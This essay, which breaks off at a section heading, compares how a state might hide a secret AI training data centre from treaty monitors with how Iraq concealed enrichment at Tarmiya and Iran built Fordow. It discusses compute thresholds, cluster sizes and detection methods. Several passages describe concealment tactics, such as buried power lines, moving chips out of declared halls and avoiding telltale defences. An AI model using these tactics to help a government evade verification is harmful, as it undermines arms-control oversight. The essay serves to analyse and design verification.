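# Hiding a State AI Data Centre from Treaty Inspectors, Compared with Hiding a Nuclear Site

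## What a treaty on AI training would have to detect

In arms control, an undeclared site is a facility that a treaty requires a state to report but the state has not. Iraq pursued uranium enrichment in secret while inspectors regularly visited other parts of its nuclear programme. Iran dug an enrichment plant into a mountain at Fordow, and Syria built a reactor at al-Kibar inside what looked like an ordinary building. Outsiders eventually found out about all three. A treaty limiting the training of artificial intelligence (AI) would face the same problem, since a government could sign it and then train a forbidden model in a secret data centre.

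An AI model acquires its abilities during training. Over weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's billions of internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples and goals its developers have set. For most of the past decade, more computation has meant a more capable model, so proposals to limit AI often limit training computation.

No treaty on AI training exists. The United States and China, whose consent would matter most, have only begun talking. At a White House summit on 24 September 2026, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Their officials had nevertheless just held a first dialogue on AI, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The two leaders also agreed to open a channel for AI safety, according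 to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and that Washington had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). None of these understandings, as reported, limits how much computation anyone may use for training.

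### The rule and its verification

Under a typical proposal for such a limit, states agree on a number of operations, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. Anyone who plans to train a model with more than that number must declare the run and the data centre that will host it, and must let monitors check that the run meets the treaty's conditions. Smaller runs are exempt. The most common figure is 10²⁶ operations, which California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already use to decide which models their safety rules cover.

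*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs. The first is to check that declared uses of computing power are what the state says they are, including that a model came from the stated training run and that its test results are genuine. The second is to establish that there are no undeclared uses. A state could hide a forbidden run inside a data centre that monitors already know about, which they could counter by carefully accounting for that centre's chips. Or it could use a data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that monitors have never heard of. The nuclear comparison matters most in this last case, which is the counterpart of Fordow and al-Kibar.

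Much of the new verification technology helps least with finding undeclared data centres. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, two of which depend on devices attached to the chips, either taps on the network between them or sensors that measure things like power use. Installing either requires knowing where the chips are. The personnel-based layers (whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence) can reveal an undeclared site, but Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. They class satellite images only as a supplement, less robust than the six main layers.

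Nuclear verification supplies most of the vocabulary for the search:

- **Safeguards** are the accounting, monitoring and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based body in the United Nations family, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They start from what a state declares.
- **National technical means** are a state's own remote ways of watching another state, such as satellites and intercepted signals. They need no permission from the country under observation.
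- **Human intelligence** is information from people, including spies, defectors and whistleblowers.
- **Environmental sampling** is the collection of dust, soil or water for laboratory analysis. Inspectors wipe surfaces in and around a building with cloths, and a single microscopic grain of uranium can show that somebody enriched it, and roughly how far.

### How much computing a violation takes

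Estimating how hard a secret AI site would be to find requires some idea of its size. A convenient example is a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one task, and an H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. This reference cluster draws about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts for each chip with its share of servers, networking and cooling, which is a little more than an average American household uses.

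An H100 can in principle perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training. Real runs achieve less, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, and 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is a reasonable figure. The whole cluster therefore delivers

100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second,

and to reach the threshold it needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

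Smaller clusters take proportionally longer if each chip works as efficiently as before. The last column gives the times for a threshold one-tenth as high.

| Cluster size (H100e) | Time to 10²⁶ operations | Time to 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 3 days |
| 25,000 | 116 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 289 days |

A state that wanted to cross the 10²⁶ line in secret would thus need something like the reference cluster for a month, or a quarter of it for four months. The line no longer lies well below the computation used to train the best models, so a state that barely crossed it could gain more than a little. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations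 to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, wrote that in many cases the figure was far lower, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The totals include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward.

Kaplan attributes recent gains more to better algorithms than to bigger training runs. According to 凤凰网's account of his argument, a developer might in future stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. A treaty that required declaration only above that threshold could then let much of the training it was meant to control go undeclared.

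On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. The example was Plan A, a proposal for developers to publish their algorithmic advances, on the assumption that every cluster large enough to exploit them would be monitored. If a frontier model needs fewer chips than the planners assumed, some clusters able to train one may be too small to be on any monitoring list. Another commenter concluded that covert projects are easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

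There is reason to discount this somewhat, because Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models. Vladimir Nesov noted in the same thread that the strongest ones could have used more computation. He gave the example of Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. Suppose it took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and the year's new techniques cut the requirement to a third. Matching that model would still take 10²⁶ operations, and matching its successors would take more. These figures are an outsider's guesses, but they illustrate how much the amount of computation a treaty would have to detect depends on which capability it is trying to prevent.

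The final training run also uses only part of the computing power needed to develop a model. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning consume so much of it. A secret laboratory trying to reach the frontier on its own would need chips for its failed experiments too, which would give inspectors more to find. A laboratory that could copy published methods would avoid much of this extra computing, which is especially awkward for Plan A.

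The obvious fix is a lower threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for reducing the legal one for large developers to 10²⁵ operations. In a domestic law, this would mostly mean more paperwork. Under a treaty, it would also make sites harder to find. The reference cluster passes 10²⁵ operations in three days and a cluster of 10,000 chips passes it in a month, so inspectors would have to look for sites a tenth the size, and there are many more of those. Another fix is to limit what models can do instead of how many operations their training uses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and Kaplan would add tests of the finished model's abilities. Both kinds of measurement require access to the model, so inspectors would still have to find the site first, by looking for chips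 and [the buildings and power that serve them].

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

AI is often compared with nuclear technology, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on the nuclear domain. For hidden sites, the comparison rests mostly on physical requirements. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and which only large, specialised plants can make in quantity. A frontier model needs advanced chips, which are also scarce, and large halls to run them in.

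AI supply chains may be easier to monitor than nuclear ones. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Miles Brundage, who also worked on the Baker paper, thinks they are much simpler to monitor because there is only one TSMC (the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips) and only one ASML (the Dutch company that builds the most advanced machines for printing them), whereas there are nine nuclear powers. He expects this advantage to fade as the number of data centres to track grows. Tracking the world's ten largest looks feasible, but tracking the top hundred would be much harder, and the top thousand harder still. This concern has become more serious since Kaplan's disclosure.

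Critics of the comparison say AI and nuclear technology are too different. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published by AI Frontiers, bases its argument on AI being a general-purpose technology. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, and Christopher David LaRoche, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote a 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* on the problems with the analogy. In a podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), they discuss what eight decades of nuclear governance can teach about AI, and argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

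That last argument is about priorities and does little to solve the problem of detection, though a government that cannot see what its own companies are training cannot accurately declare it either. The general-purpose objection is more serious. Uranium enriched to weapons grade has few innocent uses, whereas the chips that train a forbidden model also run chatbots and weather forecasts. A threshold for AI training would also be harder to fix than a nuclear one. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as a "significant quantity", roughly what a first bomb might take. Those amounts are fairly stable because they depend on physics, while the computation needed for a given AI capability falls every year.

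In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) argue that verification is one of the areas where the nuclear analogy still offers guidance. They say the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political, even where technology also set limits, and that people proposing AI agreements should expect the same. They want technical work to start now, before any diplomatic opening, and they warn against planning around the worst case.

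The negotiations over a comprehensive nuclear test ban show what is at stake in that warning. In early 1963, as Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative*, Washington and Moscow disagreed over how many on-site inspections each side would accept in a year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three, and the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

Panda and McKeon also complain that people writing about AI switch freely between two kinds of verification. IAEA safeguards check that a country isn't using its civilian nuclear programme to make weapons. Arms control verification lets each party to an agreement judge whether the others are complying, sometimes through very intrusive inspections and sometimes entirely from a distance. The complaint applies to any lesson drawn from Iraq, Iran and Syria, which had all renounced nuclear weapons by treaty and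 accepted safeguards. An AI treaty between the United States and China would instead be an agreement between rivals, each far better able to refuse inspectors than Iraq was in 1991.

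## How Iraq hid enrichment inside an inspected nuclear programme

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building with French help at Tuwaitha, its nuclear research centre near Baghdad. Iraq had belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) since 1969. Under the treaty, most of the world's states renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards. After the raid Iraq's leaders discussed whether to leave the treaty. *Iraqi Inspections* (Kay, 1993) reports that the scientists wanted to leave, but the diplomats wanted to stay because leaving would draw attention to the secret work. Saddam Hussein asked Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who came to run the secret programme, whether membership would hinder it, and Jaffar told him it would not.

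David Kay, who led three IAEA inspection teams in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, considers that answer one of the most important lessons of the case. A government weighing the same choice should never be able to feel so sure. Jaffar was right for about nine years, and IAEA inspectors were visiting the site of the enrichment research for much of that time.

### What Iraq built

Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238. A bomb needs the rarer, slightly lighter uranium-235. Enrichment raises its share, usually to 90 per cent or more for a weapon. Iraq tried several enrichment methods and got furthest with electromagnetic isotope separation, which dates from the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bombs. A machine called a calutron turns uranium into electrically charged atoms, fires them in a beam and bends the beam with a powerful magnet. The paths of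 the lighter atoms bend more sharply, so they land in a different collector. Each machine yields very little, and its operators have to stop it to remove the product, so a useful plant needs dozens of calutrons, with huge magnets and a great deal of electricity.

The United States gave the method up once it had something more efficient. Kay and Jay Davis, an accelerator physicist who served on two of the inspection teams, explain its appeal to Iraq in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*. The country had cheap hydroelectric capacity that stood idle much of the time. The basic data were unclassified, and any research laboratory could buy the parts. Iraqi engineers added modern computer controls, which kept the machines running more of the time. They decided against another method, gaseous diffusion, partly because they expected the purchases to attract attention.

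Work on calutrons began at Tuwaitha in 1982. In 1987, according to NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Overview*, Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to build a production plant at Tarmiya, on the Tigris north of Baghdad. That year it also decided to build a replica at Ash Sharqat, further north. Tarmiya's main hall had room for 70 separators. Davis and Kay estimate that at full output the plant could have produced 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. But when the war began in January 1991, only eight separators were running and 17 were in assembly. By Iraq's own account, the plant had yielded about 600 grams of uranium with an average enrichment of 4 per cent.

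Iraq was also developing gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas in very fast rotors. It had obtained leaked European designs and imported materials for thousands of machines. By 1991 it had successfully tested a design and was building a factory to produce the machines. This effort was less advanced, but it might have been much harder to find if it had matured. Davis and Kay note that a thousand centrifuges, enough to make material for several bombs a year, are fairly easy to conceal because they are so small.

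### What the inspectors could see

IAEA inspectors went to Tuwaitha twice a year to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Leslie Thorne, a former IAEA safeguards official who led one of the 1991 inspections, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that these facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site and that the rest was clearly in use for something. The press had speculated about secret work for years, but nobody had given the agency hard information.

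Safeguards at the time applied to nuclear material that the state had declared, so routine inspections did not cover a building without any declared material in it. The IAEA could request a special inspection of such a building, but it had never used this power, and Davis and Kay found no record of any NPT member asking it to do so in Iraq. The IAEA's directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies.

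The IAEA also put very little effort into inspections. Garry Dillon of the agency's Iraq Action Team estimates, in a Carnegie Endowment collection, that it spent about ten person-days a year inspecting Iraq during the 1980s. He puts the cost for the decade at no more than $1 million, compared with Iraqi spending of up to $5 billion.

Iraq cheated even inside the quarter that inspectors saw. Its scientists irradiated undeclared uranium in the safeguarded Soviet-built reactor and separated a few grams of plutonium. A bomb takes kilograms, so the amount had no military value, but inspectors had visited that reactor for years without noticing.

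An AI treaty could have the same gap. Suppose a state declares two of the eight halls in a large data centre and lets monitors account for every chip in them. Unless the monitors can also inspect the other six, they would know about as little about those halls as the IAEA knew about the undeclared work at Tuwaitha. The declared halls would even make cheating easier, because they give the state an innocent explanation for the power lines, the cooling equipment and the engineers.

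### Why Tarmiya looked ordinary

Tarmiya had no declared nuclear work to serve as cover. The complex was about 3.5 kilometres on a side and visible to satellites, and before the war US intelligence had a low-grade report from a human source that it might be nuclear. The analysts who studied the satellite pictures did not believe the report because, according to Kay, they could see no security fence, anti-aircraft guns or power supply, and the site resembled many other industrial complexes around Baghdad.

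All three observations were correct. Tarmiya needed no fence because the surrounding area was a military exclusion zone. Its electricity came in underground from a substation that Davis and Kay placed several kilometres away, although Kay later gave the distance as 25 kilometres. Kay believes the Iraqis knew what photo interpreters look for. They had obtained leaked information about American satellites, and they could work out how Washington had collected the intelligence it shared with them during their war with Iran.

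Iraq's calutrons went undetected partly because almost nobody was looking for them. American analysts had dismissed the method as slow and inefficient, according to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991), and most experts assumed that Iraq would use centrifuges. Kay calls this mirror imaging, the habit of expecting another country to solve a problem the way one's own country did. Analysts who have ruled out calutrons are unlikely to recognise a calutron plant in photographs.

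Tarmiya's electrical figures are worrying for a search for AI data centres. The buildings beside its main hall held about 130 one-megawatt transformers, and its substation could supply 175 megawatts. The reference cluster draws about 130 megawatts, so a middle-income country at war hid the supply lines for a load of that size from American satellites in the 1980s. Iraq never had to hide the load itself. With eight separators out of 70 in operation, Tarmiya gave off only a fraction of the heat it would have produced at full power, and nobody knows whether the disguise would have lasted if it had reached that level.

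### How the programme came to light

The programme's exposure began by accident early in the war, when a US aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at Tarmiya's largest building. Reconnaissance pictures taken 48 hours later showed five huge cranes and more than a hundred people pulling objects like giant frisbees out of the damage. Nobody in Washington knew what the objects were, but the frantic salvage showed that the site was important, and large air raids then destroyed both Tarmiya and its twin at Ash Sharqat.

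In April 1991, UN Security Council Resolution 687 made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. It required Iraq to declare all its weapons of mass destruction and formally gave inspectors access to any place in the country. Iraq replied that it had no material usable in nuclear weapons. When the first IAEA team reached Tuwaitha in mid-May, it found ruins stripped of equipment. Some buildings showed signs of further demolition after the bombing, and there were burned records inside and outside. At Tarmiya, the team noticed an enormous electrical supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit Iraq's statement that the site made transformers.

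While that team was still in the country, an Iraqi defected. He said he was an electrical engineer who had worked on a huge electromagnetic separation project. Veterans of the Manhattan Project's calutron programme then studied the inspectors' photographs from Tarmiya and began to make sense of the layout.

Just after the first team left, satellites recorded Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. On 23 June a second team tried to enter the military base where the discs had been taken. Guards refused to let the team in until three days later, when the base was empty. Image analysts in Washington found the equipment again at a compound near Fallujah and sent Kay a coded message, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992).

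On 28 June the inspectors arrived at Fallujah without warning, which Davis and Kay believe was a first for an on-site inspection. The guards again kept them out but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about a hundred trucks leaving through the back of the compound. Colleagues drove around the base, caught up with the convoy and photographed it, and Iraqi security men fired at them. The discs were magnet parts for calutrons, and a complete magnet weighed more than 50 tons. A European foundry had cast the iron cores in a rough shape chosen to avoid suspicion, and Iraq had finished them at home.

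Faced with the photographs and the threat of tougher sanctions, Iraq declared its enrichment work on 7 July, along with nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. It continued to deny wanting a bomb until late September, when a forty-five-person team led by Kay searched two sites in central Baghdad. A senior Pentagon official told the New York Times that a recent defector had identified for Western intelligence the building and room that held the documents. The building stood across the street from hotels where inspectors had been staying for months.

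The team found personnel and procurement records, along with calculations for an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the nuclear core. Iraqi authorities held the inspectors in a parking lot for four days to get the papers back. About 70,000 pages eventually reached Vienna, and in October Iraq admitted it had researched nuclear weapons.

This was at best a partial success for arms control verification. Evidence from defectors and satellites might be available under any treaty, but the inspectors' work at the water tower and in the parking lot depended on rights that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country. Iraq obstructed the inspectors for weeks despite those rights.

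### What Hussein Kamel added

In August 1995 General Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of all Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Before it knew what he would say, Iraq gave inspectors large quantities of documents on centrifuges and weapon design, and access to staff it had kept away from them, according to *Timeline Iraq* (2004) by Jacques Baute, who ran the IAEA office responsible for Iraq at the time of writing.

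The documents and new declarations revealed that, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had planned a crash programme to make a single bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its research reactor fuel, all of which was under IAEA safeguards. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that Iraq intended to remove the fuel after the inspectors' routine visit in November 1990 and have the metal for the weapon ready by April. The war stopped the plan. Inspectors who came twice a year might have discovered the loss only when the metal was ready. Inspecting data centres twice a year under an AI treaty would give a cheat even more time to spare, since the reference cluster can complete 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

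UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records Kamel's conversation with inspectors in Amman. UNSCOM was the UN Special Commission that handled Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. Kamel confirmed that the main centrifuge centre had been at Rashdiya, in northern Baghdad. Iraq had already admitted to the centrifuges but kept Rashdiya out of its declarations by insisting that the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a known site. Kamel said that no nuclear work was continuing, but that the blueprints still existed on microfiche.

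He also denied that there had been a crash programme, although Iraq's government had just described one to the inspectors. The best-placed defector was wrong, or lying, about one of the most important facts. The inspectors could tell because they had documents and other witnesses to check his account against. In the same conversation he described Khidir Hamza, a former colleague who had left Iraq, as a professional liar. He and the IAEA's Maurizio Zifferero agreed that a document linked to Hamza was a fake.

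By October 1997 the IAEA had what it called a coherent picture of Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq had never produced a nuclear weapon, and there was no sign that it could still make useful amounts of weapons material. The agency cautioned, and repeated to its member states in 1998, that any attempt to prove a whole country free of easily hidden items inevitably leaves some uncertainty.

### The false positive of 2002

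Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. This was a false positive, a finding of a violation where there is none.

The physical evidence was mainly Iraq's attempts to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. Centrifuge rotors are thin, strong tubes, and most of the agencies concluded that Iraq wanted these for enrichment. Iraq said they were for artillery rockets. Specialists at the US Department of Energy, who knew centrifuges best, thought the tubes were probably not meant for centrifuges. The State Department's intelligence bureau went further and disputed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme at all.

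Some human sources and documents were false or misleading. Several governments gave the IAEA forged papers describing an Iraqi agreement to buy uranium from Niger. Hamza told a US Senate committee in July 2002 that Iraq could have enough material for three bombs by 2005. The most notorious fabricator, an Iraqi refugee code-named Curveball, invented mobile germ laboratories and said nothing about nuclear weapons. His story helped to support the claim in the CIA's public paper of October 2002, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, that most of Iraq's biological weapons effort was larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War.

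IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By 17 March 2003 they had carried out 237 inspections at 148 locations, most of them unannounced, and entered more than 1,600 buildings, according to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003). They sampled Iraq's main rivers with methods sensitive enough to detect radioactive isotopes from hospitals. They interviewed the old centrifuge specialists and learned that fewer than a third still worked at the company that had succeeded their group. They also investigated the tubes in detail and found no evidence that Iraq had wanted them for anything but rockets.

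UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003) reported that Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, had told the Security Council in January that inspectors could give credible assurance "within the next few months". On 7 March he said they had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, repeated the claim about the tubes to the Council the same day, according to Democracy Now! (2003). Inspections stopped ten days later, before the agency had finished its review, and the invasion began on 20 March.

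The United States then sent its own investigators, the Iraq Survey Group, who could go anywhere and question anyone. Their first leader was Kay, who had written with Davis in 1992 that Iraq would probably restart its programme "if left alone". Early in 2004 he said that "we were all wrong". A Newsweek columnist quoted the remark and replied that the UN inspectors had been right, in a column that the IAEA reprinted beside Baute's article. In its final report that autumn, the group concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, and it found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it. The Senate's intelligence committee had already decided that the intelligence never supported the 2002 judgement.

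The earlier failure probably helped to cause this one. After Tarmiya, analysts knew that Iraq could hide a huge plant in plain sight, so a lack of visible evidence no longer reassured them. Suspicion was reasonable, because Iraq had lied for years and was still breaking sanctions to buy equipment, but there was no longer a routine way to settle it. Baute writes that without inspections, people accepted the most pessimistic readings of vague intelligence, and he doubts that many of the concerns would have survived a visit. His agency has an obvious interest in saying so, but the record of early 2003 supports him. In about three months, inspectors undermined claims that satellite images and defectors' accounts had not settled in four years.

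Iraq is the clearest precedent for Panda and McKeon's warning against planning around the worst case. A verification system for AI that raised an alarm over every unexplained shipment of chips would catch more cheats, but it would also raise more false alarms like the one over Iraq's aluminium tubes, which were mistaken for centrifuge parts.

### From declared material to undeclared sites

After the discoveries of 1991, the IAEA had to check whether a state's declaration was complete, no longer just whether it was correct, which meant looking for unreported sites. Inspectors in Iraq had shown how useful it was to analyse particles wiped from surfaces and to receive intelligence from member states. In 1997 the agency's board adopted the Additional Protocol, an optional supplement to safeguards agreements that obliges states that accept it to report more and give inspectors wider access.

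Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the older system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, while the strengthened version has no known major failure. That record may overstate how well the strengthened system works, because a site that stayed hidden would not appear in it, and governments planning to cheat can decline to adopt the Protocol.

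Baute thinks the new powers would have prevented most of what Iraq did in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That is plausible, since inspectors already visited Tuwaitha and lacked only the right to enter the other three-quarters of the site. But access rights would have helped at Tarmiya only if somebody had first given the IAEA a reason to go there, and the only lead was a weak report that American analysts had investigated and rejected.

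## How Iran buried the Fordow enrichment plant and how it was found

In Iran, the IAEA got the kind of lead it had lacked at Tarmiya. On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told reporters in Washington that the government was secretly building a nuclear site near Natanz, south of Tehran. The group thought the site would make reactor fuel. That December, the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, concluded from satellite pictures that the site was a centrifuge enrichment plant.

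Iran built the underground halls at Natanz by digging a pit, constructing the halls in it and covering them over, rather than by tunnelling. *New Activities at the Esfahan and Natanz Nuclear Sites in Iran* (Brannan and Albright, 2006) includes a series of images, beginning in 2002, that shows the halls before and after they were covered with dirt and concrete.

Iran may not have broken any rule by building the plant in secret. At the time, it had to give the IAEA design information only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, and none had arrived yet. In February 2003 the agency persuaded Iran to accept a stricter rule that requires a state to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build it.

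Clear evidence of a violation came from Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Iran said the workshop had only made centrifuge parts and that Iran had never tested a centrifuge with uranium. Inspectors doubted this, because a country was unlikely to build a plant for tens of thousands of centrifuges without testing some first. Iran did not let them take samples until August 2003, after it had extensively renovated the building. The inspectors wiped surfaces to collect samples, and laboratories still found particles of enriched uranium that did not fit Iran's account. In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas between 1999 and 2002.

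Some of the particles were highly enriched, which looked like a sign that Iran had worked on bomb material. Iran blamed second-hand parts from abroad. The IAEA later compared the particles with samples from Pakistan, where the parts had come from, and its results mostly supported Iran. The swipes had exposed a lie, but the highly enriched particles probably didn't come from Iranian work on bomb material.

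After 2003, Natanz was a poor place to make uranium for a bomb. Inspectors would notice if Iran enriched to weapons grade there, and if Iran expelled them, everyone would assume it was building a bomb. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), an official said that Iran's obvious option was therefore another secret underground plant, and that American and allied agencies had spent several years looking for one. Knowing what sort of plant to expect gave them an advantage over the analysts who missed Iraq's calutrons.

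### What satellites could see

The second plant was at Fordow, about 20 kilometres north of the city of Qom, in tunnels under a mountain. An estimated 80 to 90 metres of rock lay above it. The land belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that answers directly to Iran's supreme leader.

Commercial satellites photographed the site repeatedly. *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-purposed* (Brannan, 2009) describes two covered tunnel entrances and a heap of excavated earth in a June 2004 image. Little had changed by March 2005. A follow-up, *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009), reports no new construction in June 2006, but building materials and what may have been a cement store a year later. By January 2009 there was a much larger excavation, which Iran had covered by September.

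These pictures showed that Iran was digging but not why, since Iran has many tunnels on military bases. When Western leaders announced on 25 September 2009 that there was a secret plant near Qom, outside analysts still could not identify it with confidence. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Satellite Imagery of Two Possible Sites of the Qom Enrichment Facility* (2009) offered two candidates, one of which was Fordow. Both were tunnel complexes inside military compounds 30 to 40 kilometres from the city.

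Air defences and fences protect a secret site but also draw attention to it. According to Time's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure*, Fordow first caught the CIA's attention in 2006, when Iran moved an anti-aircraft battery there. Iraq had left its Tarmiya site without such defences, which helped convince analysts that it was unimportant.

### How Western agencies became sure

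Official documents from September 2009 show that Washington had watched the Fordow site for several years. The US government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, an unclassified set of prepared answers, dates its "high confidence" that the site was an enrichment plant only to early 2009. The US State Department's *Existence of a Covert Uranium Enrichment Facility in Iran* (2009), a cable to American embassies, also says that confidence increased then. It adds that within Iran's atomic energy organisation, only the most senior officials knew about the plant.

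The White House briefing makes the process sound more orderly. An official told reporters that the agencies had information "from the very beginning" that Iran intended to build a secret centrifuge plant, and had only been waiting for construction to advance. The official said that a tunnel like this could have had several uses at an early stage, so announcing it too soon would have been a terrible mistake. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, said the government had waited because it wanted to be sure it was right about the site's purpose, in an interview reported in *Gates* (Gilmore, 2009).

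Gates's version fits the other evidence better. An American counterterrorism official told Time that analysts had considered several alternatives. Roland Jacquard, a security consultant in Paris, said that some had suspected the site was a decoy, meant to hold Western attention while the real work went on elsewhere. After wrongly judging that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, the agencies also had good reason to take their time.

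The details of how they finally settled the question come from press accounts, so they are less certain. Jacquard told Time that information from hacked Iranian computers had helped. Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, confirmed that there had been covert operations around the site but would not describe them.

*Executed British mole was key to eliminating any doubts that Iran pursued* (2023), a New York Times article republished by the Irish Times, gives much of the credit for exposing Fordow to Alireza Akbari, a former Iranian deputy defence minister who spied for Britain. Officials told the reporters that Britain passed Akbari's information about Fordow to Israel and other allies in April 2008. Until then, Western agencies had seen the digging in satellite images but thought it was for a military store.

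Iran executed Akbari in January 2023. His family denies that he was a spy, and Akbari said his televised confessions were coerced. Britain has never confirmed the story, which rests largely on anonymous officials. If true, it would explain how the agencies learned what was inside a tunnel they already knew about, which satellite images could not show. It would also show the limits of keeping a secret within the atomic energy organisation, since Akbari's career was in defence.

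### The letter and the first inspection

On Monday 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA in a short letter that it was building a "new pilot fuel enrichment plant", according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009). On Thursday, American, British and French intelligence officers briefed the agency in Vienna on what they knew. On Friday, the leaders of the three countries announced the discovery at a summit in Pittsburgh.

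American officials had been preparing the briefing since the summer, partly in case the secret leaked. They told reporters that Iran had written because it had learned that the West knew about the plant. But in the US government's prepared answers, the response to why Iran had revealed the plant at that moment was "We do not know."

Iran said it wanted a protected reserve plant where enrichment could continue because Natanz was under threat of military attack. Global Issues' *NIE Reveals Qom Facility Followed 2007 Bush Threats* (2009) argues that Iran was hedging against an American air attack and disclosed the plant once the danger seemed to have receded. The attacks in 2025 showed that the threat was real, but the threat does not explain why Iran sent the letter in that particular week.

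Inspectors visited on 26 and 27 October and could enter every part of the plant. Construction was at an advanced stage, with pipes, electrical cabinets and mountings in place but no centrifuges. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges in 16 cascades, groups connected so that each stage enriches the uranium a little more. The layout matched the detailed information that Western governments had supplied. This was an impressive result for the intelligence agencies, especially so soon after their errors about Iraq's weapons.

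Fordow's size supported the Western suspicion. Three thousand centrifuges were too few to keep a power reactor supplied with fuel, and Iran had designed Natanz for 54,000. The US government estimated that Fordow could make roughly one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium a year. But a reserve plant meant only to keep enrichment going might also be small, so Fordow's size alone did not settle the argument over Iran's intentions.

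Iran told IAEA inspectors that some of the equipment at Fordow had come from Natanz. The IAEA had been monitoring the nuclear material and installed cascades at Natanz, but this did not reveal the second plant. A state could similarly move chips from a declared data centre to a secret one unless monitors tracked each chip.

### When Iran had to declare the plant

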